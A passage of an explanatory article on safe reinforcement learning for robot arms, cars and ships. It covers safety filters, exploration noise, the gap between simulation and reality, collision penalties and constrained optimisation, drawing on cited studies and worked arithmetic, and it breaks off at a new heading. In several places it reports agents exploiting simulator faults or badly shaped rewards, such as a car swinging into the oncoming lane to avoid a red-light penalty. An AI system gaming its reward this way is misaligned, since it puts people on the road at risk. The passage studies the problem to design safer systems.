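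The robot still needs people to label attempts, correct mistakes and reset the scene. Amin and colleagues describe its exploration as "largely greedy", meaning it mostly takes the actions it already rates best and tries new ones only through small random variations and human corrections. This works because the demonstrations have already taught it to act sensibly. Exploring so little also makes practice safer, but the robot is unlikely to discover a completely different way to fold a shirt.

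Several projects from 2026 try to reduce how much physical practice robots need. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trains a vision-language-action model inside a world model learned from videos of real robots, and a second model judges whether each imagined attempt succeeded. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) also uses feedback from a world model for RL. Its average success rate on four real tasks rose from 43.4 to 75.1 per cent, while π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, reached 61.4 per cent. The largest gains were in tasks involving a cup and a laptop. These scores are lower than those of Amin and colleagues' model, but the tasks differ, so the scores don't show which method is better.

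### What limits the damage

Luo and colleagues needed a controller that would stay safe even when the agent chose actions at random. For tasks that involve contact, they used impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring connected it to the position the agent has chosen. The force on an object in its way is roughly

$$F = k\,(x_{\text{target}} - x)$$

where $k$ is the stiffness of the spring, $x$ is the gripper's actual position and $x_{\text{target}}$ is the chosen one. If the stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre and the agent chooses a point 30 centimetres below the tabletop, the arm presses on the table with 300 newtons, about the weight of a 30-kilogram load. Luo and colleagues therefore also limited the target. If it could be at most 1 centimetre from the gripper, the same command would produce only 10 newtons.

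This limit works whatever the policy has learned, as does a boundary on the workspace. Cars and ships lack most of these protections:

| Protection | Robot arm | Car in traffic | Ship under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed workspace | Yes | No, it shares the road | No, it shares the water |
| Limited contact force | Yes, through the controller | No, its momentum is too great | No, its momentum is far greater |
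| Quick, safe stop | Yes, in a fraction of a second | Only partly, as stopping in a lane can cause a crash | No, a large ship may need over a kilometre |
| Person who can take over | Yes | Yes, but often with only a second or two to react | Yes, but they may need to act minutes ahead |
| Cheap failures and easy resets | Usually | No | No |

A car or ship can carry a person ready to take over, as the vessel in Cui and colleagues' trial did. That person has to prevent every accident, while someone supervising a robot arm can let it make most of its mistakes.

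### Arms that work near people

An arm loses much of this protection when a person works beside it. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) adds a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and blocks or changes unsafe ones. The filter ensures that the arm can always stop before a person comes within its reach.

The agent chooses a new target for the arm's six joints up to five times a second. The filter plans a path to that target and, 250 times a second, checks the next small part of the path followed by a braking manoeuvre. It computes all the space the person could occupy before the arm has stopped, assuming that no part of the body moves faster than 2 metres per second. If the arm would enter that space, the filter rejects the new movement and the arm follows the last braking manoeuvre that passed the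 check, so it never has to find a safe way to stop in an emergency.

At the speed and braking limits that Thumm and Althoff set, a joint moving at full speed takes about 0.23 seconds to stop. A person's hand could travel 45 centimetres in that time. A slower arm stops sooner, so it can work closer to a person.

They tested the filter in a simulation, using recorded movements of a person who walks up to a table and works with a wrench. When the task was to reach random positions, the arm of an agent trained without the filter hit the person while moving in about 20 per cent of episodes, or about 1,200 of the 6,000 in a full training run. The agent trained with the filter had no such collisions, and both agents ended up reaching their goals about 65 per cent of the time. Most of the filtered agent's other episodes ran out of time, often because the person was blocking the goal.

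In a harder test, the person stood in the arm's most direct path. The unfiltered agent collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and never learned to get around the person. Each collision ended the episode, so the agent had little chance to explore the space past the person. The filtered agent could continue after a bad choice, and it learned to reach the goal.

The guarantee covers both training and use, but it depends on accurate measurements of the person's position and on the arm following its planned path exactly. A person swinging an arm quickly can also move faster than 2 metres per second. The filter does not stop people from walking into the arm once it is stationary, which happened in about 10 per cent of the random-position episodes. Thumm and Althoff count these collisions as safe, which is reasonable if the gripper is empty but not if it is holding a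 knife.

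## Why is random exploration unsafe, and does simulation solve the problem?

A car or ship that learned by trial and error in traffic would learn partly from collisions. A robot arm behind a fence can learn this way because its failures do almost no harm.

An untrained network has no information about which actions are harmful. Its first estimates come from random numbers, so it may rate accelerating towards a pedestrian above braking. The estimate improves only when the training data include a bad outcome from that action or from one the network treats as similar. Engineers can't easily predict how widely the network will generalize from a bad outcome. An agent that has hit a traffic cone may become less likely to hit a bollard but learn little about cyclists.

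Small risks are especially hard to learn about safely. Suppose a way of merging causes a crash once in 100 attempts. An agent that tries it 100 times has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no crash at all, and would then rate the manoeuvre as safe. After 300 attempts that chance falls to 5 per cent, but the agent will have crashed three times on average.

The argument that random exploration is unsafe assumes that the agent has no prior knowledge or outside help. Engineers can give it examples of human driving to copy, a person who can take over, a filter that blocks unsafe actions, or a simulator in which crashes do no harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) says that unconstrained exploration keeps RL out of many safety-critical uses, and presents a method that limits what a car tries at junctions by predicting what will happen.

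### Why useful noise is more dangerous

An agent that makes ten decisions a second and picks a random action 5 per cent of the time acts randomly once every two seconds on average. Many of these actions have little effect, because each lasts a tenth of a second and the next decision can correct it.

Suppose the noise in an agent's steering moves a car about 5 centimetres to the left or right at each decision. If each nudge is independent of the last, the nudges mostly cancel. After 20 nudges, the car is typically about 22 centimetres off course ($5 \times \sqrt{20}$). If all 20 had gone the same way, it would be a metre off.

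Noise that cancels is also bad at discovering anything. To change lane, a car has to move about 3.5 metres sideways, and independent nudges typically move it only 35 centimetres in five seconds. The agent would practically never find out what happens when it changes lane. Researchers therefore often use noise that persists from one decision to the next, such as an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \theta(\mu - x_t) + \sigma\epsilon_t$$

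Here $x_t$ is the current noise, $\mu$ is its average (usually zero), $\epsilon_t$ is a new random number and $\sigma$ sets how much that number counts. The constant $\theta$ sets how quickly the noise returns to its average, so a share $1-\theta$ of each nudge carries over to the next. If the typical nudge stays at 5 centimetres, the drift after two seconds depends heavily on that share:

| Share of each nudge carried over | Typical drift after two seconds |
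|---|---|
| None | 22 cm |
| 40 per cent | 33 cm |
| 90 per cent | 74 cm |
| All | 100 cm |

The noise most likely to reveal a useful manoeuvre is therefore also the most likely to take the car across the centre line.

Even one random action can be unsafe on a ship. Krasowski and Althoff's agent chooses an action every ten seconds, and its options include turning at about 1 degree a second, so a single random choice can turn the ship by 10 degrees. If the agent doesn't correct this, the ship will be about 180 metres to one side of its original course after another kilometre.

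### How many collisions a ship agent needs

The same experiment gives a rough idea of how dangerous such learning would be at sea. Krasowski and Althoff trained some agents without checking their actions, for 3 million steps each, in simulated encounters with one other vessel. These agents collided in about 5 per cent of training scenarios, and the rate stayed fairly stable throughout.

The number of collisions in a training run has to be estimated from episode length. An episode lasts at most 170 steps, so 3 million steps contain at least 17,600 episodes. At a collision rate of 5 per cent, that is about 880 collisions. Most episodes were probably shorter. In tests after training, one type of unchecked agent averaged about 57 steps per episode. If its training episodes were equally short, the estimate rises to about 2,600 collisions.

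Three million ten-second steps add up to about 11 months at sea, so the estimates imply two to eight collisions a day. The simulated ship is a container vessel 175 metres long.

An ordinary voyage would involve far fewer critical encounters than training, because the researchers built every training scenario around one. But the agent learns to avoid other vessels only by meeting them, so sailing through empty water between encounters would spread the collisions over more years without teaching the agent to prevent them.

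### A real car that learned in 15 minutes

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) nevertheless let a real car learn to follow a lane by trial and error on 250 metres of private road. They describe this as the first use of deep RL (RL with many-layered neural networks) on a full-sized autonomous vehicle.

The car was a two-seat electric Renault Twizy with one forward-facing camera. The agent chose a steering angle and a target speed, with Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise added during training. Its reward was its forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver took over, so the agent received more reward for going further without intervention. The driver then returned the car to the middle of the lane while the onboard computer spent about 25 seconds updating the policy. In the more successful version, another network first compressed each camera image into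 a short list of numbers.

| Policy | Training episodes | Distance driven in training | Training time | Takeovers in the 250 m test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | – | – | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | – | – | – | 11 |
| RL from raw images | 35 | 299 m | 37 min | 1 |
| RL from compressed images | 11 | 196 m | 15 min | 0 |

In this experiment, the agent learned from the takeover, rather than from a crash, that the car had reached a bad position. An agent can therefore learn about some harms before they happen, as long as a person recognises them in time.

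The conditions made this unusually easy. An episode also ended if the car exceeded 10 kilometres an hour, and in the better run the car averaged only about 18 metres per episode. When other drivers wanted to use the road, the researchers could stop the episode and delete it from the training, so the agent learned nothing about traffic. They had also chosen the learning settings in a simulator beforehand. The amount of noise was a compromise, because larger random movements covered more situations but were harder for the safety driver to anticipate.

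At higher speeds, a driver has far less time to correct a steering error. If a car 1.8 metres wide is in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane and turns 3 degrees off course at 10 kilometres an hour, it reaches the edge of the lane in nearly six seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, it takes 0.6 seconds, probably less time than the driver needs to react.

Takeovers also become rarer as the agent improves, which weakens the training signal, as Kendall and colleagues point out. At one takeover every 18 metres, a kilometre of driving provides about 55. At one every 10,000 kilometres, 100 cars each driving 200 kilometres a day would provide a total of two a day.

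Real driving experience also accumulates slowly. The Gigaflow policy trained on the equivalent of 9,500 years of driving, and 1,000 real cars would have to drive nonstop for nine and a half years to match that. Learning to follow a lane at walking or cycling speed takes much less driving, but a city driver has to handle situations that might come up only once a year.

### Exploring in simulation and driving without noise

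Researchers usually reply that the agent can explore in a simulator, where a collision hurts nobody. After training, they remove the random noise, so the policy takes the highest-rated action. This is a good answer to the argument so far.

A policy trained in a simulator learns which actions are harmful there. Where the simulator is wrong, the policy may rate a dangerous action highly, and the first real test of that action takes place on the road. Removing the exploration noise doesn't prevent this and may make the error more regular, since every car with the same policy will make the same mistake in the same situation.

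Training also tends to exploit a simulator's errors. An agent tries millions of manoeuvres and keeps the ones that score well, including some that score well only because the simulator is wrong. In Sisask and colleagues' tests, a fault in the simulation's rules let a car avoid a red-light penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane. Errors in the simulated tyres or traffic could reward equally bad habits that are harder to spot.

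The simulation-to-reality gap is the set of differences between a simulator and the real world that make a trained policy behave worse in the real world. Its size depends on what the simulator gets wrong and whether the policy relies on those details.

### What simulators get wrong

One source of error in simulation is the model of how the vehicle moves. Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, list tyre temperature, tyre pressure, load and road surface among the things that affect a car's motion. They consider it infeasible to model all of these accurately.

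For example, suppose a policy trains only on dry roads, where the car can brake at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity and stop from 50 kilometres an hour in about 12 metres. It learns that at this speed it can wait until an obstacle is 15 metres away before braking. On a wet road, where the car can brake at only 0.5 times gravity, the car would still be moving at about 24 kilometres an hour when it reached the obstacle.

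Steinecker and colleagues try to make the policy depend less on such details. Their policy drives a simple virtual car, which has no model of tyre slip, and predicts its path for the next four seconds. Conventional controllers make the real car follow the virtual one. The virtual car waits for a step if the real car falls too far behind and takes two steps at once if the real car gets ahead.

The real car normally lags by about 0.1 seconds and at worst by about 0.2, in which time it travels 2.2 metres at the top test speed of 11 metres per second. The researchers report that the method transferred to a real car without retraining, on a closed 1.9-kilometre route. But the task was to follow a recorded path, so the test gives little evidence of whether the planner would choose a safe path in traffic.

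Simulators can also give an agent information that no real sensor provides. CARLA, for instance, can supply an exact overhead map of the road and everyone on it. In a real car, a program has to reconstruct this map from sensor readings. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) reconstructed it from a single front camera and compared the result with CARLA's exact map in 200 scenes.

The reconstructed map reached only about 20 metres ahead, which a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers in 1.4 seconds. The researchers scored each category by dividing the area where both maps showed it by the area where at least one did, so a perfect match would score 1. The road scored 0.35. Lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights all scored below 0.01. The camera system could detect a vehicle but place it slightly off, which is enough to ruin this score, but a planner that has always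 had exact positions may react badly even to that small error.

Rowe and colleagues treat the gap between simulation and reality as a problem of perception, and retrained only the part of their network that interprets images. They tested the planner on benchmarks rather than on roads, so they could not show how much error a real car's motion would still cause.

Simulators can also lack rare, dangerous events. Xu and colleagues note that recordings of real driving contain few of them, and a simulator built from those recordings will have the same gap. Such events are rare at sea too, where Krasowski and Althoff found only 49 critical encounters in a month of ship-tracking data from three large areas off the US coast. A program can generate thousands of such encounters in minutes, but only of the kinds that someone thought to include.

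Other people's reactions are probably the hardest thing to simulate. Simulated drivers that replay recordings or run copies of the policy do not reliably reproduce how real drivers hesitate, wave another car through or speed up to close a gap. Engineers can measure tyre grip on an empty test track, but to measure how people respond to an unusual manoeuvre, they eventually have to perform it around people, which brings back some of the risk that the simulator was supposed to remove.

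### How much performance is lost

Huang and colleagues measured what happened to a driving policy as they removed the advantages of simulation one at a time. Their agent learned to drive in the CARLA simulator with SAC, and a vision-language model supplied part of its reward during training. At first, the agent received the exact map and controlled the simulated car directly. For use in a real van, the policy instead chose a speed and path curvature, which a conventional controller carried out.

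| Version, all tested in CARLA | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Exact map, direct control | 57% |
| Exact map, control suitable for a real van | 37% |
| Camera-based map and suitable control, after retraining | 27% |
| Camera-based map and direct control, no retraining | 20% |

The retrained policy had lost more than half of its original success rate while still in the simulator. It succeeded in eight of 30 episodes, collided in nine and ran a red light in 13. The version without retraining succeeded at a rate equivalent to six in 30, so the apparent benefit of retraining could easily be due to chance.

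The researchers then ran the retrained policy in a full-sized Ford E-Transit van in Madison, Wisconsin, without any training on real roads. In 20 trials of each task, it succeeded 18 times at following another vehicle, 16 times at getting around a stationary obstacle and 15 times at handling a stop sign.

These results look better than the simulated ones, but the tasks were much easier. Each was short and isolated, the van could not exceed 15 kilometres an hour, and all the trials took place on one day. The trials show that the policy could operate a real vehicle, but they don't measure how much the move from simulation to reality worsened its driving. Even at such low speeds, the safety driver had to step in during four of the 20 stop-sign trials.

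A simulated test can miss failures that occur in a real vehicle. A second policy, trained with a simpler reward, succeeded in six of 30 episodes in CARLA, almost as many as the first policy. In the van, it succeeded in only two of 20 stop-sign trials, and the safety driver intervened in 16. Neither policy had failed at a stop sign on the simulated test routes, where all the failures involved red lights or collisions.

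An agent can lose almost all of its performance when it moves from simulation to the physical world. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) reports that an agent scoring about 11.6 in simulation scored below 0.03 in the physical set-up. This result concerns AI in connected devices, so it is not evidence about cars or ships.

Small boats have done much better. Batista, Aravecchia and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surface Vehicle Control*, trained an agent to steer a 1.35-metre catamaran over pieces of floating waste. To succeed, the boat had to pass within 30 centimetres of a target up to 10 metres away. Training took about ten minutes on one GPU and used domain randomisation to vary the boat's drag, balance and thrust.

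The researchers first tested the agent in a second simulator with separately written physics, so that it couldn't rely on errors in the first. For each setting of the boat's balance and drag, they tried 399 combinations of distance, angle and starting speed. The agent succeeded almost every time, even when they moved the boat's centre of mass 12.5 centimetres to one side. The success rate of a model predictive controller fell sharply as the centre of mass moved, but that controller used a fixed, simplified model of the boat. A controller with a better model might have succeeded more often.

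On the water, Batista and colleagues attached a 4-kilogram weight to one side of the boat and a floating net of water bottles that pulled it off centre. They report that the agent still performed reliably. This is good evidence that a policy can transfer from simulation when training covers the disturbances it will meet.

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026) later used the same model of boat to look for the causes of the remaining gap between simulation and reality. They ran matching tests in simulation and on the water under 14 types of disturbance. In both, a program imitated the output of the boat's camera, which let them separate errors in the boat's motion from errors in what the camera detected. The boat came within centimetres of its targets, and an inaccurate model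 of the thrusters caused most of the loss in performance.

Thrusters are easy to model incorrectly in a simulator. Batista and colleagues had measured the force each command produced when held constant. When they examined the electrical signals, they found that a control chip also limited how quickly the command could change. A simulator based only on the force measurements would let the agent reverse thrust faster than the real boat could.

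Neither study required the boat to avoid other vessels. The results suggest that engineers can narrow the gap between simulation and reality for physical effects they can measure or vary in training, but there is much less evidence that they can do so for traffic. Huang and colleagues' tests in CARLA suggest that replacing an exact map with a camera-based one can by itself make a policy perform much worse.

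### Learning from recordings

Offline RL avoids exploration by training the agent only on a fixed set of recordings. Unlike simple imitation, it uses rewards to judge the recorded actions, so the agent can learn to prefer the better ones and combine good parts of different drives.

*Learning robust driving policies without online exploration* (2021) applied this to a real car. A network first learns to predict how well centred the car will be in its lane, and at what angle to the road, if a known policy keeps driving. An RL policy then uses these predictions to choose its actions. The paper reports smoother and more robust driving on new roads and past damaged or distracting lane markings. According to the paper, this was the first practical demonstration of its kind on a real vehicle, and more work is needed to establish how well the approach scales to large amounts of human driving.

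The main difficulty is that the agent can't check its estimates. Suppose the recordings show that braking in a certain situation is worth 1 point. Nine other manoeuvres are worth nothing, but no driver in the recordings tried them, so the agent's estimates for them are typically wrong by about a point in either direction. The highest of those nine estimates will average about 1.5, and the agent would choose an untried manoeuvre over braking about four times in five.

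An agent that could explore would try the manoeuvre, get a poor result and correct its estimate. An offline agent cannot do this, so researchers usually penalise actions that are rare in the recordings, or otherwise keep the policy close to what the recorded drivers did. This makes the policy safer but limits how much it can improve on those drivers.

The recordings contain few of the situations that matter most. More varied recordings would help, as they did for the robot arms that learned to grasp from a mixture of careful and exploratory attempts, but on a road someone would have to make those exploratory attempts first. Although offline RL can make good use of recorded mistakes, it offers no safe way to collect examples of new ones.

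### When a deployed policy continues to learn

The argument against physical exploration applies equally to a policy that keeps exploring after its release. Even a low rate of random actions adds up across a fleet. If 1,000 cars each make ten decisions a second, one random action per million decisions would produce 36 random actions an hour.

A policy can also keep learning without added noise, but it then gets no direct evidence about the actions it doesn't take. Learning this way still isn't safe, because every update can change how the car drives. After retraining, for example, Guan and Li's planner had three times as many unsafe scenes as before. If a car updated itself this way overnight, its owner would discover the new failures in traffic.

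Ordinary driving also provides unbalanced training data. A car that spends months on quiet motorways gets thousands of hours of practice at staying in its lane and almost none at emergency braking, so further training could weaken its ability to brake in an emergency. Xu and colleagues list this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, among the familiar difficulties of training end-to-end driving systems.

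A more cautious approach is to keep the policy fixed while it is driving. The cars record what happens, engineers use the recordings to correct the simulator, and the agent explores further in simulation. The engineers can then test the new version and withhold it if it drives worse. This keeps deliberate experiments off the road, but in any situation the corrected simulator still gets wrong, the new version will have its first real trial in traffic.

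## Why does a penalty in the reward not guarantee safety?

An agent that explores in a simulator can't hurt anyone while it learns, but it still learns whatever behaviour the reward favours. Engineers usually subtract points for collisions, but the policy that earns the most reward may still accept some risk, as when a car changes lane to pass a truck.

### How much risk a penalty allows

Suppose an agent earns $R$ points for reaching its goal and loses $C$ points for a collision, which also ends the episode. It can take a safe detour that costs $D$ points in lost time, for a return of $R - D$. Or it can take a shortcut that ends in a collision with probability $p$. The shortcut has the higher expected return if

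$$(1-p)R - pC > R - D, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{D}{R+C}$$

The sum $R + C$ appears because a collision also costs the agent the reward for reaching the goal.

Krasowski and Althoff give their ship agents 50 points for reaching the goal and subtract 50 for a collision. At each decision, the agent also loses 0.001 points for every metre between the ship and its direct route. An agent that takes a detour 200 metres off the route for ten decisions therefore loses 2 points. Leaving aside the other terms in the reward, the best policy is to stay on the direct route whenever the risk of collision there is below 2/(50 + 50), or 2 per cent.

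The agent accepts more risk to avoid a larger detour. If the detour lost it 10 points, the agent would accept a risk of up to 10 per cent. Small risks also add up. A voyage with ten shortcuts, each with a 1.9 per cent risk, would end in a collision about 17 per cent of the time.

The penalties for other outcomes matter too. Krasowski and Althoff subtract 40 points if the ship stops, and end the episode so training can move on to a more useful situation. By the same arithmetic, stopping to avoid a collision gives a higher expected reward than continuing only if the risk of colliding is above 90 per cent.

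### What a very large penalty does to learning

Lowering the accepted risk for the 2-point detour to one in a million would require $R + C$ to be 2 million. The collision penalty would then be about 40,000 times as large as the one in the ship study.

An untrained agent might collide in half of its attempts. With a penalty of nearly 2 million points per collision, trying to reach the goal would then average about minus 1 million points. If staying still carries no penalty, moving is the better choice only once the agent collides in fewer than one attempt in 40,000. An agent that has learned to stay still gets no practice at moving, so it may never reach that rate.

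Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that an agent that refuses to move has correctly learned that it can't yet drive safely. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves.

Even then, very rare collisions would disrupt learning. Suppose the shortcut causes one collision in a million attempts, and the agent updates its policy after every 10,000 attempts. About 99 updates in 100 would include no collision. In the other, a single collision would lower the average return by 200 points, a hundred times what the shortcut saves. The agent would need around 100 collisions, or 100 million attempts, to estimate the average loss to within about 10 per cent.

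### Why a trained agent still collides

A collision after training can have one of three causes:

- The reward describes the wrong goal, for example by paying for speed and ignoring red lights.
- The reward includes the right things, but its numbers make some collisions worth risking.
- A safer policy would earn a higher return, but training did not find it.

Raising the penalty makes sense only if it is too small. A larger penalty does not make up for a missing rule, and it may make training harder.

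Knox and colleagues describe a way to check whether the reward is causing an agent's bad behaviour. An engineer takes a run that contains the behaviour, changes it just enough to remove it, and compares the returns of the two versions. The reward is probably at fault if the bad run scores higher, while a lower score suggests that the agent has probably not learned well enough. When the outcome depends on chance, the engineer has to compare average returns, because a risky shortcut scores well every time it succeeds.

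Researchers often leave out the information this test needs. Knox and colleagues closely examined eight papers with shaped rewards, and only three reported the agents' returns. The others used measures such as success rates, which don't show whether the reward or the training caused the collisions. Krasowski and Althoff's agent still collided in 2.85 per cent of tests even though it was penalised for breaking the COLREGS, and that figure alone doesn't show the cause either.

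### Errors in published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on RL for driving, ten of them in detail, using eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four checks is faulty, while failing one of the others is a warning.

| Check | What the review found |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a way of driving, without safeguards, instead of for results? | At least 13 of 19 papers paid for a way of driving |
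| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| How much risk does it allow? | All 9 allowed more than a drunk teenager's |
| Can the agent earn points by behaving badly? | A racing agent kept to the middle of the track instead of taking the best line |
| Does it leave out something important? | Comfort is an example |
| Does it count the same thing twice? | Separate penalties for collisions and repair costs would overlap |
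| Did the designers adjust it until the agent behaved well? | All 8 teams that described their process had done so |
| Does the paper describe the task fully? | Only 1 of 10 did |

Knox and colleagues imagined one car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and another that never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would prefer that the car stay parked, but seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return, because the car had earned points for progress before it crashed. CaRL's simple reward would also give about 49 points to a car that crashed halfway and none to one that stayed parked.

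Knox and colleagues measured how much risk a reward allows by calculating how many kilometres a car must average between crashes before driving scores better than staying parked. For example, if the reward is 1 point per kilometre and a crash subtracts 100 points, driving scores the same as staying parked at one crash per 100 kilometres. To raise that threshold to the American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres, the penalty would have to be 829,000 points.

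Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and its driving would still count as acceptable. The estimate of how often drunk teenagers crash is rough, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

The calculation also counts later rewards in full, although nearly all the papers discounted them in training. The behaviour that scores highest in the calculation may therefore not score highest under the discounted reward the agent was trained to maximise.

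Shaped rewards can be harmful in less obvious ways. The reward in one paper penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Adjusting the reward by trial and error can hide such problems, because the designers only see how the agent behaves in the situations they test.

The papers in the review are several years old, but checking rewards was still difficult in 2024, when *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* found no comprehensive way to validate them apart from these manual checks. The paper calls it impractical to work out by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour in something as complex as driving.

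### Limiting the expected harm

A constrained Markov decision process keeps harm out of the reward and gives it a separate limit. Each step has a cost $c_t$, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, as well as a reward. The agent looks for the policy with the highest return whose expected total cost stays within a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

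Engineers no longer have to guess how large the penalty for a collision should be, because they can state an acceptable rate directly. But the limit applies only to the average. If a collision ends the episode and there is no discounting, a limit of 0.01 allows an average of one collision per hundred episodes. A fleet making a million trips a day could meet that limit and still have 10,000 collisions daily.

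Discounting loosens the limit further. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a collision at step 200 counts as 0.13 of a collision. If every collision happened that late, the same limit would allow about 7.5 per cent of episodes to end in a collision.

The best policy may also take all the risk the limit allows. Suppose a shortcut saves 2 points and has a 2 per cent risk of collision, and a collision forfeits only the 50 points for reaching the goal. The shortcut then gains 1 point on average. If the limit is 0.01 collisions per trip, the best policy is to take the shortcut on half of all trips, which causes an average of one collision per hundred trips.

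Researchers commonly solve these problems with a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, which turns the limit back into a penalty:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, this is ordinary RL with a penalty of $\lambda$ points per unit of cost. The algorithm adjusts the penalty after each round of training, using a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big)$$

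The penalty rises when the agent collides more often than the limit allows and falls when it collides less often. In the shortcut example, suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0 and the step size is 500. The agent takes the shortcut every time, so its cost is 0.02 and the penalty rises by 5 points a round. After ten rounds the penalty reaches 50, where the shortcut and the detour are equally good. Above 50 the agent stops taking the shortcut, its cost drops to 0, and the penalty falls by 5 points a round until the shortcut is the better choice again.

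If the limit were set to zero, the multiplier could never fall, because the cost can't be less than zero. The penalty would grow with every collision, and the agent might stop moving. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* that these methods often fail to eliminate violations, mainly because the agent has fewer examples to learn from as violations become rare.

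### Exceeding the limit during training

In the shortcut example, the agent exceeded the limit during the first ten rounds, before the penalty was large enough. Real agents also take time to respond to a change in the penalty. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) shows that this delay can make the cost swing above and below the limit throughout training.

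The swings occur because the multiplier adds up past violations, so it keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling quickly. The multiplier therefore peaks just as the cost returns to the limit, and the agent becomes far too cautious. The multiplier then falls until the agent takes too many risks again. Proofs that the method eventually finds a good policy assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so training may go through many unsafe policies first.

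Stooke and colleagues address this by making the multiplier respond to the size of the current violation and how fast the cost is changing, as well as to past violations. In one simulated robot task, this greatly reduced the swings and the number of violations.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, add a correction that applies only while the agent is over its cost limit. The correction is stronger if changes to the policy have little effect on the cost, and weaker if a small change could overshoot. They report that agents got back within the limit faster on simulated navigation and movement tasks. But the correction does not stop agents from exceeding the limit in the first place.

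Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) tries to keep the policy within the cost limit at every update. It estimates how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost, then chooses the change that most increases reward while keeping the predicted cost within the limit. The prediction can be wrong, so the updated policy can still exceed the limit. Stooke and colleagues report that simpler Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better on standard tasks.

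The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against confusing Lagrangian methods with a hard safety filter. It says physical systems often still need separate safeguards during training and in use. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) similarly says the Lagrangian approach may be unsuitable if safety is crucial during training.

### How constrained agents drive

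Hu and colleagues compared ordinary SAC with a Lagrangian version of SAC and with their own method, GTR2L. Their longest test route took the simulated car through junctions and a roundabout and onto a highway. They trained each agent for 2,000 episodes and repeated the training five times.

| Method | Collisions during training | Collision rate in tests | Success rate in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
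| SAC | 556 | 24% | 72% |
| Lagrangian SAC | 454 | 17% | 81% |
| GTR2L | 284 | 5% | 95% |

GTR2L uses a learned model to predict how other vehicles will respond to the car. It uses these predictions to calculate a risk score, weighting the predicted cost at 0.9 and the model's uncertainty at 0.1. A Lagrange multiplier penalises the agent if the average score exceeds 0.5. During tests, if the model rates an action as too risky, the system adds random noise to it, but the new action isn't necessarily safer.

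These are large improvements, although the comparison with ordinary SAC slightly favours GTR2L. In the basic reward, the agent gains 100 points for reaching the goal and loses only 1 for a collision, so little besides the rewards it would miss discouraged the SAC agent from colliding. A larger penalty might have made SAC safer too. GTR2L still collided in 5 per cent of tests and about 14 per cent of its training episodes.

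Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, tested five constrained RL algorithms on recorded scenes from the Waymo and nuPlan datasets. They then gave each agent a prediction of how soon it would next collide or leave the road. Colliding or leaving the road carries a 2-point penalty. The table shows results on 1,000 new scenes from each dataset, before and after adding the prediction.

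| Algorithm | Cost, Waymo | Success, Waymo | Cost, nuPlan | Success, nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |

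The prediction usually helped on the Waymo scenes, but on nuPlan it more than doubled the cost for two of the algorithms. Only P3O improved on all four measures. CPO succeeded less often on both datasets, which Keswani and Bhattacharyya attribute to excessive caution. The recorded human drives, replayed in the same simulator, averaged a cost of only 0.16 on Waymo and 0.07 on nuPlan.

An agent can also stay within a limit in one set of conditions and far exceed it in another, because the expected cost depends on what the agent encounters. When Keswani and Bhattacharyya added a little random error to the simulated lidar (laser distance) readings, the cost for ordinary CPO rose from about 2 to over 10. The cost stayed below 3 when the agent also received the prediction as an input. TRPO-PID, which uses Stooke and colleagues' multiplier, had a cost of 1.15 on Waymo scenes but 9.70 when the same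 agent drove in nuPlan.

### Paying more attention to the worst outcomes

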